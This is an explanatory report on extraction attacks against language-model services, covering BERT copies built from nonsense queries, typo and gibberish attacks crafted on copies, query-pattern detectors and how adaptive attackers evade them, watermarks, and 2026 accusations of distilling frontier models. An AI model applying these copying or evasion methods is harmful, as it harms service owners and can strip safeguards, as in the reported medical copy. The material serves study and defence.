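Both sides in the test start from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. Its larger version, BERT-large, passes a text through 24 layers and produces a vector for each word. The vector depends on the whole text, so "bank" gets different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". Google trained BERT to predict hidden words in a large collection of ordinary text, which requires no labelled examples. To build a service, a company adds a small output stage and fine-tunes the whole network.

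### Queries made of nonsense

The researchers built the services themselves by fine-tuning BERT-large on four public data sets, so they attacked no commercial service. The sentiment model classifies a sentence as positive or negative. The inference model labels whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two models take a paragraph and a question as input. One picks out the answer from the paragraph, and the other outputs yes or no.

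The attacker generated queries in two ways, by stringing together random words from Wikipedia's vocabulary and by taking real Wikipedia sentences or paragraphs. For question answering, both methods formed a question by drawing random words from the paragraph, putting a word such as "what" in front and adding a question mark. One such question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

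For the inference task, the generators make the second sentence by replacing three random words of the first. When the researchers instead paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the service almost never returned "follows", and the copy reached only 52.0% accuracy. Shuffling the first sentence to make the second mostly produced "follows", and the copy reached 56.1%. Replacing three words gave a better mix of answers and 76.0% accuracy, which rose to 77.8% when the queries used only common words.

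To investigate why nonsense queries can teach a model anything, Krishna's team trained five versions of the question-answering service that differed only in their random seed. The five often disagreed about nonsense, but copies trained on the queries where they agreed were consistently better than copies trained on a random selection. People usually couldn't see what the models were responding to. They gave the same answer as the models on only 23% of the Wikipedia queries that all five answered identically, whereas they answered 77% of real questions correctly.

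### Accuracy and cost of the copies

Except in the last row, the attacker sent as many queries as there were examples in the service's training data. The question-answering scores are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between two answers on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, nonsense queries | Copy, Wikipedia queries | Agreement, Wikipedia queries |
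|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Inference | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Question answering | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| Yes/no, 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 84.7% |

The accuracy of the yes/no copy made with 9,427 queries overstates how well it works, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The costs are rough estimates, since Google sold a sentiment service but no inference or question-answering service, and the researchers applied its prices for similar text analysis to those tasks. Free allowances could make an attack cheaper.

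With a tenth of the queries in the table, which would cost about $6, the sentiment copy still reached 89.6%. With ten times the table's number of queries, the question-answering copy rose to 89.4, close to the original's 90.6, while the inference copy levelled off below 80%.

These queries are a poor substitute for real labelled examples, though. BERT fine-tuned on a fifth of the real question-answering data scored 86.6, about the same as the copy made with five times as many Wikipedia queries. On inference, BERT fine-tuned on a tenth of the real data scored 81.9%, and the copy scored lower even with 3.9 million Wikipedia queries. So the attack is most useful to someone who can't get labelled data for the task.

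### Why agreement matters as well as accuracy

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, separates three goals for a copy: doing the original's task well, giving the same answers as the original on the task's usual inputs, and giving the same answers on every possible input. Accuracy measures the first, and agreement with the original measures the other two. An accurate copy is enough for an attacker who wants to avoid the original's fees, but an attacker who wants to practise evading the original needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

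When a task has two possible labels, the published figures are enough to calculate how many of the original's mistakes the copy repeats. The sentiment copy disagrees with the original on 5.1% of sentences, and exactly one of them is right each time. Since the original is 1.7 points more accurate, it must be right on 3.4% of sentences and the copy on 1.7%. The original is wrong on 6.9%, so the copy repeats its mistake on 5.2%, or three quarters of the original's errors. The first yes/no copy repeats 62% of its original's errors, and the one made with 50 times as many queries repeats 75%.

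Some of this overlap would occur without any copying, because the same questions are hard for every model. The researchers trained five question-answering models separately on the real data, and these agreed with one another at 90.4 F1 on real questions, while the copy agreed with its original at only 86.6 F1. Someone with the company's training data could therefore have matched the service's answers more closely than the copy did, without querying the service.

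On new Wikipedia queries like those it had trained on, the copy's agreement with the original fell to 59.2. For the copy trained on nonsense queries, agreement on such queries was 50.5. Krishna's team take this as evidence that copy and original are far from equivalent. They are right, but the five separately trained models agreed even less, at 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on the nonsense ones, so the copies had picked up some of the original's peculiarities.

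In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) compared copies that had similarly high agreement with their original, on tasks that included text. The copies could still differ widely on other measures, such as how fairly they treated different groups of people.

### What pre-training contributes

Krishna's team tested how much the attack depends on public weights by repeating it with other networks on the question-answering task. They used XLNet-large, a public model that generally outperforms BERT, and QANet, a question-answering network that they trained from scratch. They trained QANet with and without GloVe, a public list of word vectors that don't change with context.

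| Attacker's network | Real questions and answers | Wikipedia queries | Nonsense queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet-large | 92.8 | 89.2 | 80.9 |
| BERT-large | 90.6 | 86.1 | 79.1 |
| QANet with GloVe | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| QANet without GloVe | 70.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

QANet's low score on Wikipedia queries could mean that the network is too small to imitate BERT, or that the service's answers are poor training data. The researchers ruled out both by giving QANet the real questions with the service's answers, on which it scored 79.5. The unnatural queries must therefore be the problem. They cost QANet about 20 points but BERT only 4.5, presumably because BERT already represents ordinary language well and has to learn only the task. (QANet also differs from BERT in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate pre-training completely. Training BERT's own architecture from random weights would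 have been a cleaner test.)

A copy built on XLNet was better than one built on BERT, even though the service itself was built on BERT. Similarly, against a service built on BERT-base, the 12-layer version, a copy built on BERT-large scored 84.2 and one built on BERT-base scored 83.0. For a given attacker's model, it did help if the service was built on the same model. A BERT-base copy scored 83.0 against the BERT-base service but 81.2 against the BERT-large one. Krishna's team conclude that an attacker should choose the strongest public model and treat matching the service's model as secondary.

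However, these comparisons measure accuracy, and a stronger model would be more accurate even without the service's outputs. They don't show whether the copy built from XLNet also repeats more of the original's mistakes. An attacker who wants a copy that agrees with the original may still have a reason to use the same base model.

### Copies of newer language services

Later researchers have tried the approach on real services. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports copies of OpenAI's and Cohere's commercial embedding services, which turn texts into vectors that a search engine can compare. The copies were fine-tuned from BERT-base and BERT-large on the vectors that the services returned for a single collection of search data, and they also performed well on other collections. Model Leeching targets chat models. According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), the attacker sends ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo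 questions from one task and fine-tunes RoBERTa-Large, a successor to BERT, on the replies.

Attackers can now also use a chat model as their base model. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, treated Meditron-7B, a medical language model, as a closed service and sent it 48,000 questions from public medical data sets. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B, a public model from Meta, on 25,000 of the answers. The attack cost about $12 because they used LoRA, a method that freezes the public weights and trains only small added matrices.

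A copy of Meditron made by fine-tuning LLaMA-3 reportedly answered ordinary medical questions much like the original. On harmful requests it was more dangerous, giving unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for LLaMA-3 before the fine-tuning. The training data consisted of answers to harmless questions and contained no refusals to imitate. As with BERT, agreement on one kind of input did not carry over to another.

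Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, running six attacks with 1,000 queries each. The original was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the copies started from one with 8 billion. They measured agreement between free-text answers with BERTScore, which compares the answers' word vectors. After rescaling, identical answers score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

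| Attack | Average accuracy on six tasks | Similarity to the original's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching: keep only the answer text parsed from each reply | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| Ask follow-up questions based on earlier answers | 59.1% | 0.349 |

The first two copies are equally accurate, but only the first writes in a style similar to the original's. Model Leeching discards the rest of each reply before training, so its copy doesn't learn that style.

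More queries hardly helped. The first attack reached 60.7% accuracy with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000. Most of that accuracy probably came from the public 8-billion-parameter model, which could already do these tasks. In 2019 the attacker got general knowledge of language from a public model but had to learn the task from the service. A copy that starts from a current chat model can score well after taking very little from the service, so accuracy alone is a weaker measure of how much an attacker has stolen.

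### Returning only labels and detecting odd queries

The simplest defence is to withhold the scores. This could raise the number of queries a hundredfold for Tramèr's small models, but it made almost no difference for BERT. When the services returned only labels, the accuracy of the sentiment copy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%, that of the inference copy from 77.8% to 77.1%, and that of the yes/no copy from 66.8% to 66.0%.

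A service could instead look for queries that no honest customer would send, and answer them at random. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on the service's internal representations and scores to tell real examples from Wikipedia queries. It was 99.3% accurate for natural-language inference and 98.8% accurate for question answering. It did about as well on queries made of random words, which it had not seen in training.

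Half the queries in the Wikipedia test were fake, which makes any detector look better than it would if fakes were rare. If only one query in a thousand were fake and the detector misclassified 0.7% of both honest and fake queries, it would flag about seven honest queries for every fake one, and the customers who sent those honest queries would get random answers. An adaptive attacker can also write more natural queries or collect real ones. Krishna's team therefore recommend the detector only for tasks where real inputs are hard to obtain.

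They also tried a service that had been trained to reply "no answer" using real questions that the accompanying paragraph didn't answer. It gave this reply to 97.2% of nonsense queries and 78.6% of Wikipedia queries. On questions that do have an answer, the copy made with Wikipedia queries scored 67.6, compared with the original's 82.1. But the attacker can see the "no answer" replies and discard most of them. At the Wikipedia rate, each useful answer would take about five queries, so the defence mainly increases the number of queries needed to copy the service.

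Natural queries are hard to recognise one at a time, but many of them together may differ from normal traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test windows of 1,500 queries. They turn each query into a vector and compute

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2·mean k(x, y)

where x and x′ are different queries from the window, y and y′ are different queries from known honest traffic, and k is a measure of similarity. The result is near zero if both groups come from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm if the value exceeds 95% of those found when comparing honest traffic with itself, so it needs no examples of attacks.

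The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window that contained only attack queries, including queries made from Wikipedia text as in Krishna's attack. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were attacks, and 59.0% when the share was 5%. An alarm on such a mixed window doesn't identify which of the 1,500 queries came from the attacker. The honest reference traffic also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

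In an attack on a sentiment service, the researchers then let the attacker adapt by choosing queries that resembled normal traffic. Detection at the 5% level fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%, and its agreement with the original fell from 78.3% to about 70%. The researchers tried only two ways of adapting and acknowledge that a stronger attacker might do better.

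Results for the same method were less encouraging in the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues. It caught every batch from the attack that generates follow-up questions, but none from the attack that fine-tunes on the full answers. Queries in the second attack came from a pool that was 80% real chat prompts, so they differed little from legitimate queries. Each attack was tested on only 20 batches of 50 queries, so the detection rates are imprecise. Even so, an attacker with a supply of real prompts seems to have a good way to evade this kind of monitoring.

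Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the attacker's queries instead. When a session looks suspicious, their service adds accurate but useless information to its answers, such as a mention of an obsolete medical theory. Attack software that picks its next question from names in the last answer then asks about the useless topic. In tests on GPT-4.1, with copies built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered agreement by 6.2% on average. The defence depends on the attacker choosing questions this way, and Krishna's attacker, who can write every query in advance, would have no reason to ask about these topics.

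### Planting wrong answers as a watermark

A company that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Krishna's team had the service answer a random 0.1% of queries wrongly and record those queries and answers. A copy trained on the wrong answers may memorise some of them. If the copy's owner later offers it to the public, the company can send it the recorded queries and check whether it gives the same wrong answers.

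On the inference task, 0.1% comes to about 390 planted answers. A copy that was not trained on them gave the planted answer 2.8% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a copy trained on them for three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten passes. For question answering, exact matches rose from none to 5.7% after three passes and 74.7% after ten. Even 5.7%, about five of the 88 planted answers, would be hard to explain as chance. Accuracy on real inputs fell by at most 1.4 points, so a copy's owner would have difficulty detecting the watermark from its performance.

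Watermarking means that one in a thousand queries from honest users also gets a wrong answer. The watermark can't serve as evidence if the attacker keeps the copy private. An attacker who expects a watermark can also limit how much the copy learns from any single example, train it again on different queries, or make it answer at random whenever an input exactly matches one from the training data. Krishna's team described these countermeasures but didn't test them.

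Newer schemes spread a statistical pattern over the wording of many answers, so that no single answer has to be wrong. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested three of them on copies made with 1,000 queries, and the pattern often failed to carry over. One scheme, called Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong pattern by chance. For the copy fine-tuned on full answers, the p-value was 0.32 with marked answers and 0.36 without, so neither result is evidence of copying. For the copy made with follow-up questions, it was below 0.0000001 in both cases, so a company relying on the test would have accused the owner of a copy trained only on unmarked answers.

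If a company plants wrong answers in 0.1% of its service's responses, an attacker who copies the service with 1,000 queries would receive only one planted answer on average, which is too few to prove the copying. Planting more would give the company better evidence, but its customers would get more wrong answers.

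## Turning a copied model against the original service

Attackers who have copied a service can use the copy's gradients to look for inputs that the original will get wrong. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this on four text classifiers they had built by fine-tuning BERT. Two classified reviews from Trustpilot and Yelp by sentiment, one sorted news articles into four topics, and one sorted blog posts into ten.

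### Copying a classifier and misspelling its inputs

In the first phase, the attacker fine-tunes the public BERT model on the service's answers, much as Krishna's team did, but queries the service with real texts of a similar kind. He's team used news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail to copy the news classifier and Amazon reviews to copy the other three. The service returned a score for every label. The table shows the results for an attacker who sent as many queries as the service had training examples.

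| Classifier | Queries | Cost at Google's prices | Accuracy of the service | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22.10 | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520.00 | 95.6% | 94.1% |
| News topics | 112,000 | $112.00 | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Blog topics | 7,098 | $7.10 | 97.1% | 88.2% |

IBM's prices were three times as high. With a tenth of the queries, the blog copy reached only 36.8%, but the other three stayed within six points of their originals.

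In the second phase, the attacker uses the copy to decide which words to misspell. The gradient measures how strongly the copy's score for the correct label depends on each word's vector. The attacker puts typos in the words with the largest gradients, for example by swapping two letters, hitting a neighbouring key ("0h" for "oh") or spelling a word by ear ("agg" for "egg"). A person can usually still read the text, but BERT splits words it doesn't recognise into fragments, so a single wrong letter can replace an important word's vector with the vectors of unrelated fragments.

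The attacker then sends the misspelled text to the service. He and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of these texts that the service misclassifies. They compared their attack with three older ones that don't use gradients:

| Attack | Trustpilot | Yelp | News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 18.4% | 18.5% | 25.6% | 52.9% |
| TextBugger | 21.3% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 41.2% |
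| TextFooler | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
| Typos chosen with the copy's gradients | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| The same, with five times the queries | 47.3% | 43.3% | 53.6% | 76.5% |

He et al. present the older attacks as what an attacker could do without a white-box copy. But the success of these attacks also changed with the number of queries used to train the copy, so these attacks seem to have run on the copy too, using only its outputs. If so, the table shows how much gradients help, but not how well an attacker would do with no copy. A test with typos in randomly chosen words would have helped, because some misspelled texts would fool the service whichever words the attacker picked. The success rates may also include texts that the service misclassified before anyone altered them, which on Trustpilot would be 14.5% of the total.

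### An accurate copy can be a poor proxy

Krishna's team had advised attackers to build a copy from the strongest public model and worry less about matching the service's own. For attacks with typos, matching turns out to matter a good deal. He and colleagues tried two sizes of BERT on each side, using the news classifier:

| Service built on | Copy built on | Accuracy of the copy | Transfer rate |
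|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |

Against the BERT-base service, the two copies are almost equally accurate, with the larger one slightly ahead, but the larger copy's attacks transfer 10.3 percentage points less often than those from the copy that matches the service. Against the BERT-large service, the matching copy's attacks transfer 16.6 points more often. He's team don't report repeated training runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the matching copy's attacks transferred more often in both cases.

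Accuracy measures only whether the copy gives the right label, while the attack depends on which words lead the copy to that label. Suppose two models both label "The striker scored a late goal" as sport, one mainly because of "striker" and the other mainly because of "goal". An attacker using the first model's gradients would misspell "striker", which may have no effect on the second model. In Demontis's account of transfer, the two models' gradients are poorly aligned even though their labels agree. Copies that start from the same public weights as the service probably rely on more of the same words.

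He and colleagues also built services on RoBERTa and XLNet and copied them with BERT-base. The copies were 89.3% to 89.7% accurate, but attacks made with them transferred only 27.7% to 36.4% of the time. RoBERTa or XLNet may cope better with typos, which could explain part of the drop from 47.5%. Still, a company that keeps its base model secret probably gains some protection from these attacks, even if secrecy does little to stop copying.

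### Softened scores, labels without scores, and noise

He's team tried two ways of changing the scores. The first adjusts the temperature τ in the formula that turns a model's raw outputs z into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

A high temperature τ brings the scores closer together. As τ approaches 0, the top label's score approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, which is equivalent to returning only the label. Changing the temperature doesn't affect which label comes first, so the service's accuracy stays the same. The second defence adds random noise of strength σ to each score, which can change the top label. The table gives transfer rates, with the service's accuracy in brackets.

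| Defence | Trustpilot | Yelp | News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% (85.5%) | 35.5% (95.6%) | 47.5% (94.5%) | 64.9% (97.1%) |
| Softened scores, τ = 5 | 58.7% (85.5%) | 36.1% (95.6%) | 53.3% (94.5%) | 66.7% (97.1%) |
| Label only | 40.2% (85.5%) | 21.6% (95.6%) | 33.0% (94.5%) | 51.4% (97.1%) |
| Noise, σ = 0.2 | 49.7% (85.4%) | 25.4% (95.5%) | 35.4% (94.3%) | 52.2% (95.4%) |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 28.3% (63.2%) | 16.6% (87.8%) | 20.0% (76.4%) | 32.8% (62.2%) |

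Softening the scores didn't help, and on Trustpilot and news it seems to have made the attack stronger. This isn't very surprising, because an attacker who knows τ can recover the original scores by raising each softened score to the power τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Even without doing this, the attacker can learn from the softened scores how the model ranks the less likely labels, which is useful for training a copy.

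Strong noise worked best against the attack but made the service much less accurate. At σ = 0.5, noise alone made the service wrong on 36.8% of ordinary Trustpilot reviews, while the attack succeeded on 28.3%. Because the second figure is lower, the team presumably measured transfer against the model without noise. The copy trained on these noisy answers was 82.7% accurate, compared with 63.2% for the service itself, probably because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of training examples, whereas an honest customer has to rely on a single noisy answer.

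He and colleagues conclude that a company can't stop these attacks without sacrificing the performance of its service, but their figures are a little more encouraging. Returning only labels lowered the transfer rate by 8 to 15 points on all four tasks without reducing accuracy, though customers who want the scores no longer get them. Moderate noise had a similar effect on three of the four tasks and reduced accuracy by at most 1.7 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since very weak noise (σ = 0.05) appeared to raise the transfer rate on Trustpilot to 55.0%, but the effect of returning only labels was in the same direction on every task.

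As in Krishna's tests, withholding scores barely reduced the copies' accuracy, which fell by between 0.4 and 2.6 points. But it made later attacks noticeably harder, so a company that measures only a copy's accuracy could reject a useful defence. Even with scores withheld, between 22% and 51% of the misspelled texts still got past the original service.

### Attacks on Google, Bing and Systran

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, had already carried out both phases on real services. They sent about 4.5 million English sentences to the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a network on each company's German translations. They used Transformer Big, a standard translation architecture, and mentioned no pre-trained weights, so the copies apparently learned both languages from this data alone. That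 may be one reason they needed so many more queries than He's team, though translation is also a much harder task than choosing a label.

BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how closely its short word sequences match those in a reference translation. On news text, the copies of Google, Bing and Systran scored 31.5, 32.4 and 27.6, compared with 32.0, 32.9 and 27.8 for the originals. A copy of Google's Nepali-to-English service scored 22.0, compared with 22.1 for the original and 15.1 for the best public system. At list prices, the English-to-German queries would have cost about $12,800 from Google or $6,000 from Bing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that collecting the translations from a free public web page instead would cost about $10 in computing time.

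To attack a service, they replaced words in a sentence one at a time. If e is the vector of the current word and ∇L is the gradient of the attack's loss on the copy, then replacing the word with one whose vector is e′ changes the loss by about

(e′ − e)·∇L

This is the same first-order estimate that explains transfer between image classifiers, but here it is rough because the attacker must choose from a fixed vocabulary and can't make arbitrarily small changes. At each step, the researchers computed the real loss for the 50 most promising replacements and kept the best.

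One attack tried to replace a particular word in the translation with its opposite, but the researchers barred it from putting the opposite into the English sentence. In a similar attack, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a plea for help led Google to translate the temperature as "22°C", which is mild. Another attack turned a threatening English sentence into gibberish that still produced the threat in German. This could get offensive output past a filter that checks only the input.

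| | Google | Bing | Systran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite word: success on the copy | 87.5% | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Share of those that transferred | 22.0% | 12.0% | 23.0% |
| Gibberish: success on the copy | 88.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Share of those that transferred | 17.5% | 14.5% | 11.0% |

The transfer rates count only attacks that had already worked on the copy. Multiplying each transfer rate by the success rate on the copy shows that the first attack succeeded on about 19% of all sentences for Google, 10% for Bing and 18% for Systran. These rates are modest, but an attacker who needs one embarrassing mistranslation can try many sentences.

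Phrases designed to work on any sentence did better. The researchers found them by averaging the gradient over many sentences. One phrase, added to the end of a text, made Bing drop the phrase and everything after it from the translation in 76 of 100 tests. Another changed Systran's output so much that it scored only 5.5 BLEU against the original translations. Random fragments of the same length left the score at about 60.

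Wallace and colleagues also ran the control missing from He's paper. They trained the same kind of network on public human translations, without any service's answers, and used it to attack Google. These attacks transferred 8.8% of the time, so an attacker could achieve about half the copy's success rate without querying Google in preparation.

### Translations chosen to mislead a copy

The defence proposed by Wallace and colleagues turns the idea of a proxy around, because here the defender builds stand-ins for the attacker's model. Let g be the gradient that the attacker's copy would compute when training on the service's normal translation y, and g̃ the gradient for an alternative translation ỹ. The service looks for the ỹ that maximises the angle

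arccos( g·g̃ / (‖g‖·‖g̃‖) )

so that training on it moves the copy's weights in a different direction. The defender can't see the attacker's model, so it computes the gradients on ten versions of a translation model saved at different points in training.

For each sentence, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those that differ too much from its normal one, as measured by BLEU. It returns the remaining alternative with the largest angle. If none remain or the angle is small, it returns its normal translation, which happened for 62% to 73% of sentences. The changes can be slight. For example, one alternative to "other places in the country had similar rooms" is "other sites in the country had similar rooms".

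The researchers tested this on a German-to-English model of their own, using the gibberish attack:

| Minimum BLEU match with the normal translation | BLEU between copy and service | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7 | 38.0% |
| 90 | 63.9 | 32.5% |
| 80 | 57.8 | 29.5% |
| 70 | 53.5 | 27.0% |

In one setting, the defence lowered the copy's translation quality from 34.5 to 32.7 BLEU and the service's own from 34.6 to 33.8. The service therefore keeps a small lead over the copy, but its customers get slightly worse translations. The service also has to generate 100 translations and compute a gradient for each, which is a lot of computation for a product that handles millions of sentences.

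No defence of this kind can bring the transfer rate to zero. Two models that the team trained independently on separate halves of the data still had a transfer rate of 11.5%. Measured from that baseline, the defence prevented 20% to 40% of the additional errors that copying made possible. These figures may be optimistic. The simulated attacker used the same architecture and source sentences as the service, so the defender's ten stand-ins were probably much closer to the attacker's model than they would be in practice.

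Wallace and colleagues reported the vulnerabilities to all three companies and sent them the proposed defence. They don't record any reply.

### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Proofpoint responded publicly when Will Pearce and Nick Landers of the security firm Silent Break Security copied part of its email filter. They presented the attack at a conference in 2019, and *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes the code they released with it. The filter wrote its scores into email headers, where anyone who received the headers could read them. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent many emails through the system, collected the scores, and chose one called "mlxlogscore", which usually ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer emails.

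They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, ignoring their order. Nothing in MITRE's account suggests that they used pre-trained weights, and a model like BERT would have been little help to a network whose input was only which words occur. They searched the copy for influential words and found, for example, that "asset" raised the score and "unsub" lowered it. They used these findings to write malicious emails that, according to MITRE, got past the real filter, though it gives no success rate.

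NIST's US vulnerability database published the flaw in March 2020 (*CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020). In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepts that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected but rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It argues that the copied score is only an intermediate value in its spam engine, that the product doesn't use the score directly to block spam, and that the engine plays no part in detecting malware. The company also updates its spam rules every five minutes. A good score on the copy would therefore not guarantee delivery, which is a fair objection to MITRE's broader description of the attack.

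Proofpoint recommended that customers check whether a recipient exists before passing an email on. Otherwise, a mail server further along may return the undeliverable message to its sender with the scores still in the header. As an optional step, customers could also remove the header altogether, which the company said would not affect the filter's performance. This closes the leak more completely, because an attacker would then learn only whether each email arrived.

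Proofpoint also said that most customers used a newer engine as well, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and that this engine was "not susceptible" to the attack. A copy trained on this engine's scores would probably be worse, because the scores would come from many slightly different models. But some words are likely to be scored as suspicious for every recipient, and Proofpoint's response includes no test of how well a copy would work.

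## Large-scale copying of frontier models since late 2024

Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint's filter to get emails past it. American AI companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers, by contrast, have been copying frontier language models since late 2024 to use the copies as competing products. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

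A competitor wants the original model's abilities but not its errors, so the copy's accuracy matters much more than its agreement with the original. The copy can also learn programming from one service and mathematics from another.

### How a pre-trained student learns from a service

The student in these cases is a large language model that the developer has already pre-trained, or one that someone else has published. It writes one token at a time (a word or piece of a word), after giving every possible next token a probability. The developer sends the service a question x, gets back an answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and adjusts the student's weights to lower

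−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the service actually wrote. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the service's answers in place of answers written by people.

The US agencies say six Chinese companies took billions of tokens of material. DeepSeek, one of the six, says it pre-trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Fifteen billion tokens would be about a thousandth of that, so a service's answers probably teach a student model little general knowledge, but they can still teach it how to use the knowledge it already has. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a 2024 Chinese university project in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

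A service can also act as a grader. The student writes several answers to a problem, the service scores them against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way. A student trained only on scores is not trained on any text Claude wrote, so its style may not reveal the copying.

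Anthropic also argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Jahan and Sun's medical copy gave more unsafe answers than its original, which is some small-scale evidence for this. But a developer can add its own safety training, so copying alone doesn't determine how safe the copy is.

### The companies' accusations, February to September 2026

Google and OpenAI both complained on 12 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. In a letter about DeepSeek, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese developers had moved on from collecting reasoning steps to generating synthetic data, cleaning it and training the student model to prefer better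 answers.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three laboratories had used resellers to get around this. MiniMax's campaign, the largest, concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic noticed it while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

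In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known distillation attack on its models, as Uren reported in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) then raised the figures sharply. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven accused laboratories: the four accused earlier, plus Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table shows how many exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company for which it gave a total. The June figure comes from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP.

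| Company | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – | – |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | – | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | – | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Alibaba | – | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Zhipu | – | – | over 3.4 million (June and July) |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't simply be added. The increase for DeepSeek could reflect more copying, better detection or a wider definition of what counts as copying.

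Some of the September traffic may also have been used to answer the companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customer requests on to Claude, and Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers as if Moonshot's own model, Kimi, had written them. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) notes that Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told those customers. Passing on a request is distillation only if the company also trains on the answer.

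### The US advisory and its dates

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

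The dates given for DeepSeek don't fit together. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" it distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Several of the twelve came out after that period:

| Period | DeepSeek's releases | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | V3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| January to March 2025 | R1, update of V3 | Claude 3.7 |
| April to June 2025 | update of R1 | Claude Sonnet 4, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
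| July to September 2025 | V3.1, trial version of V3.2 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| October to December 2025 | V3.2 | – |

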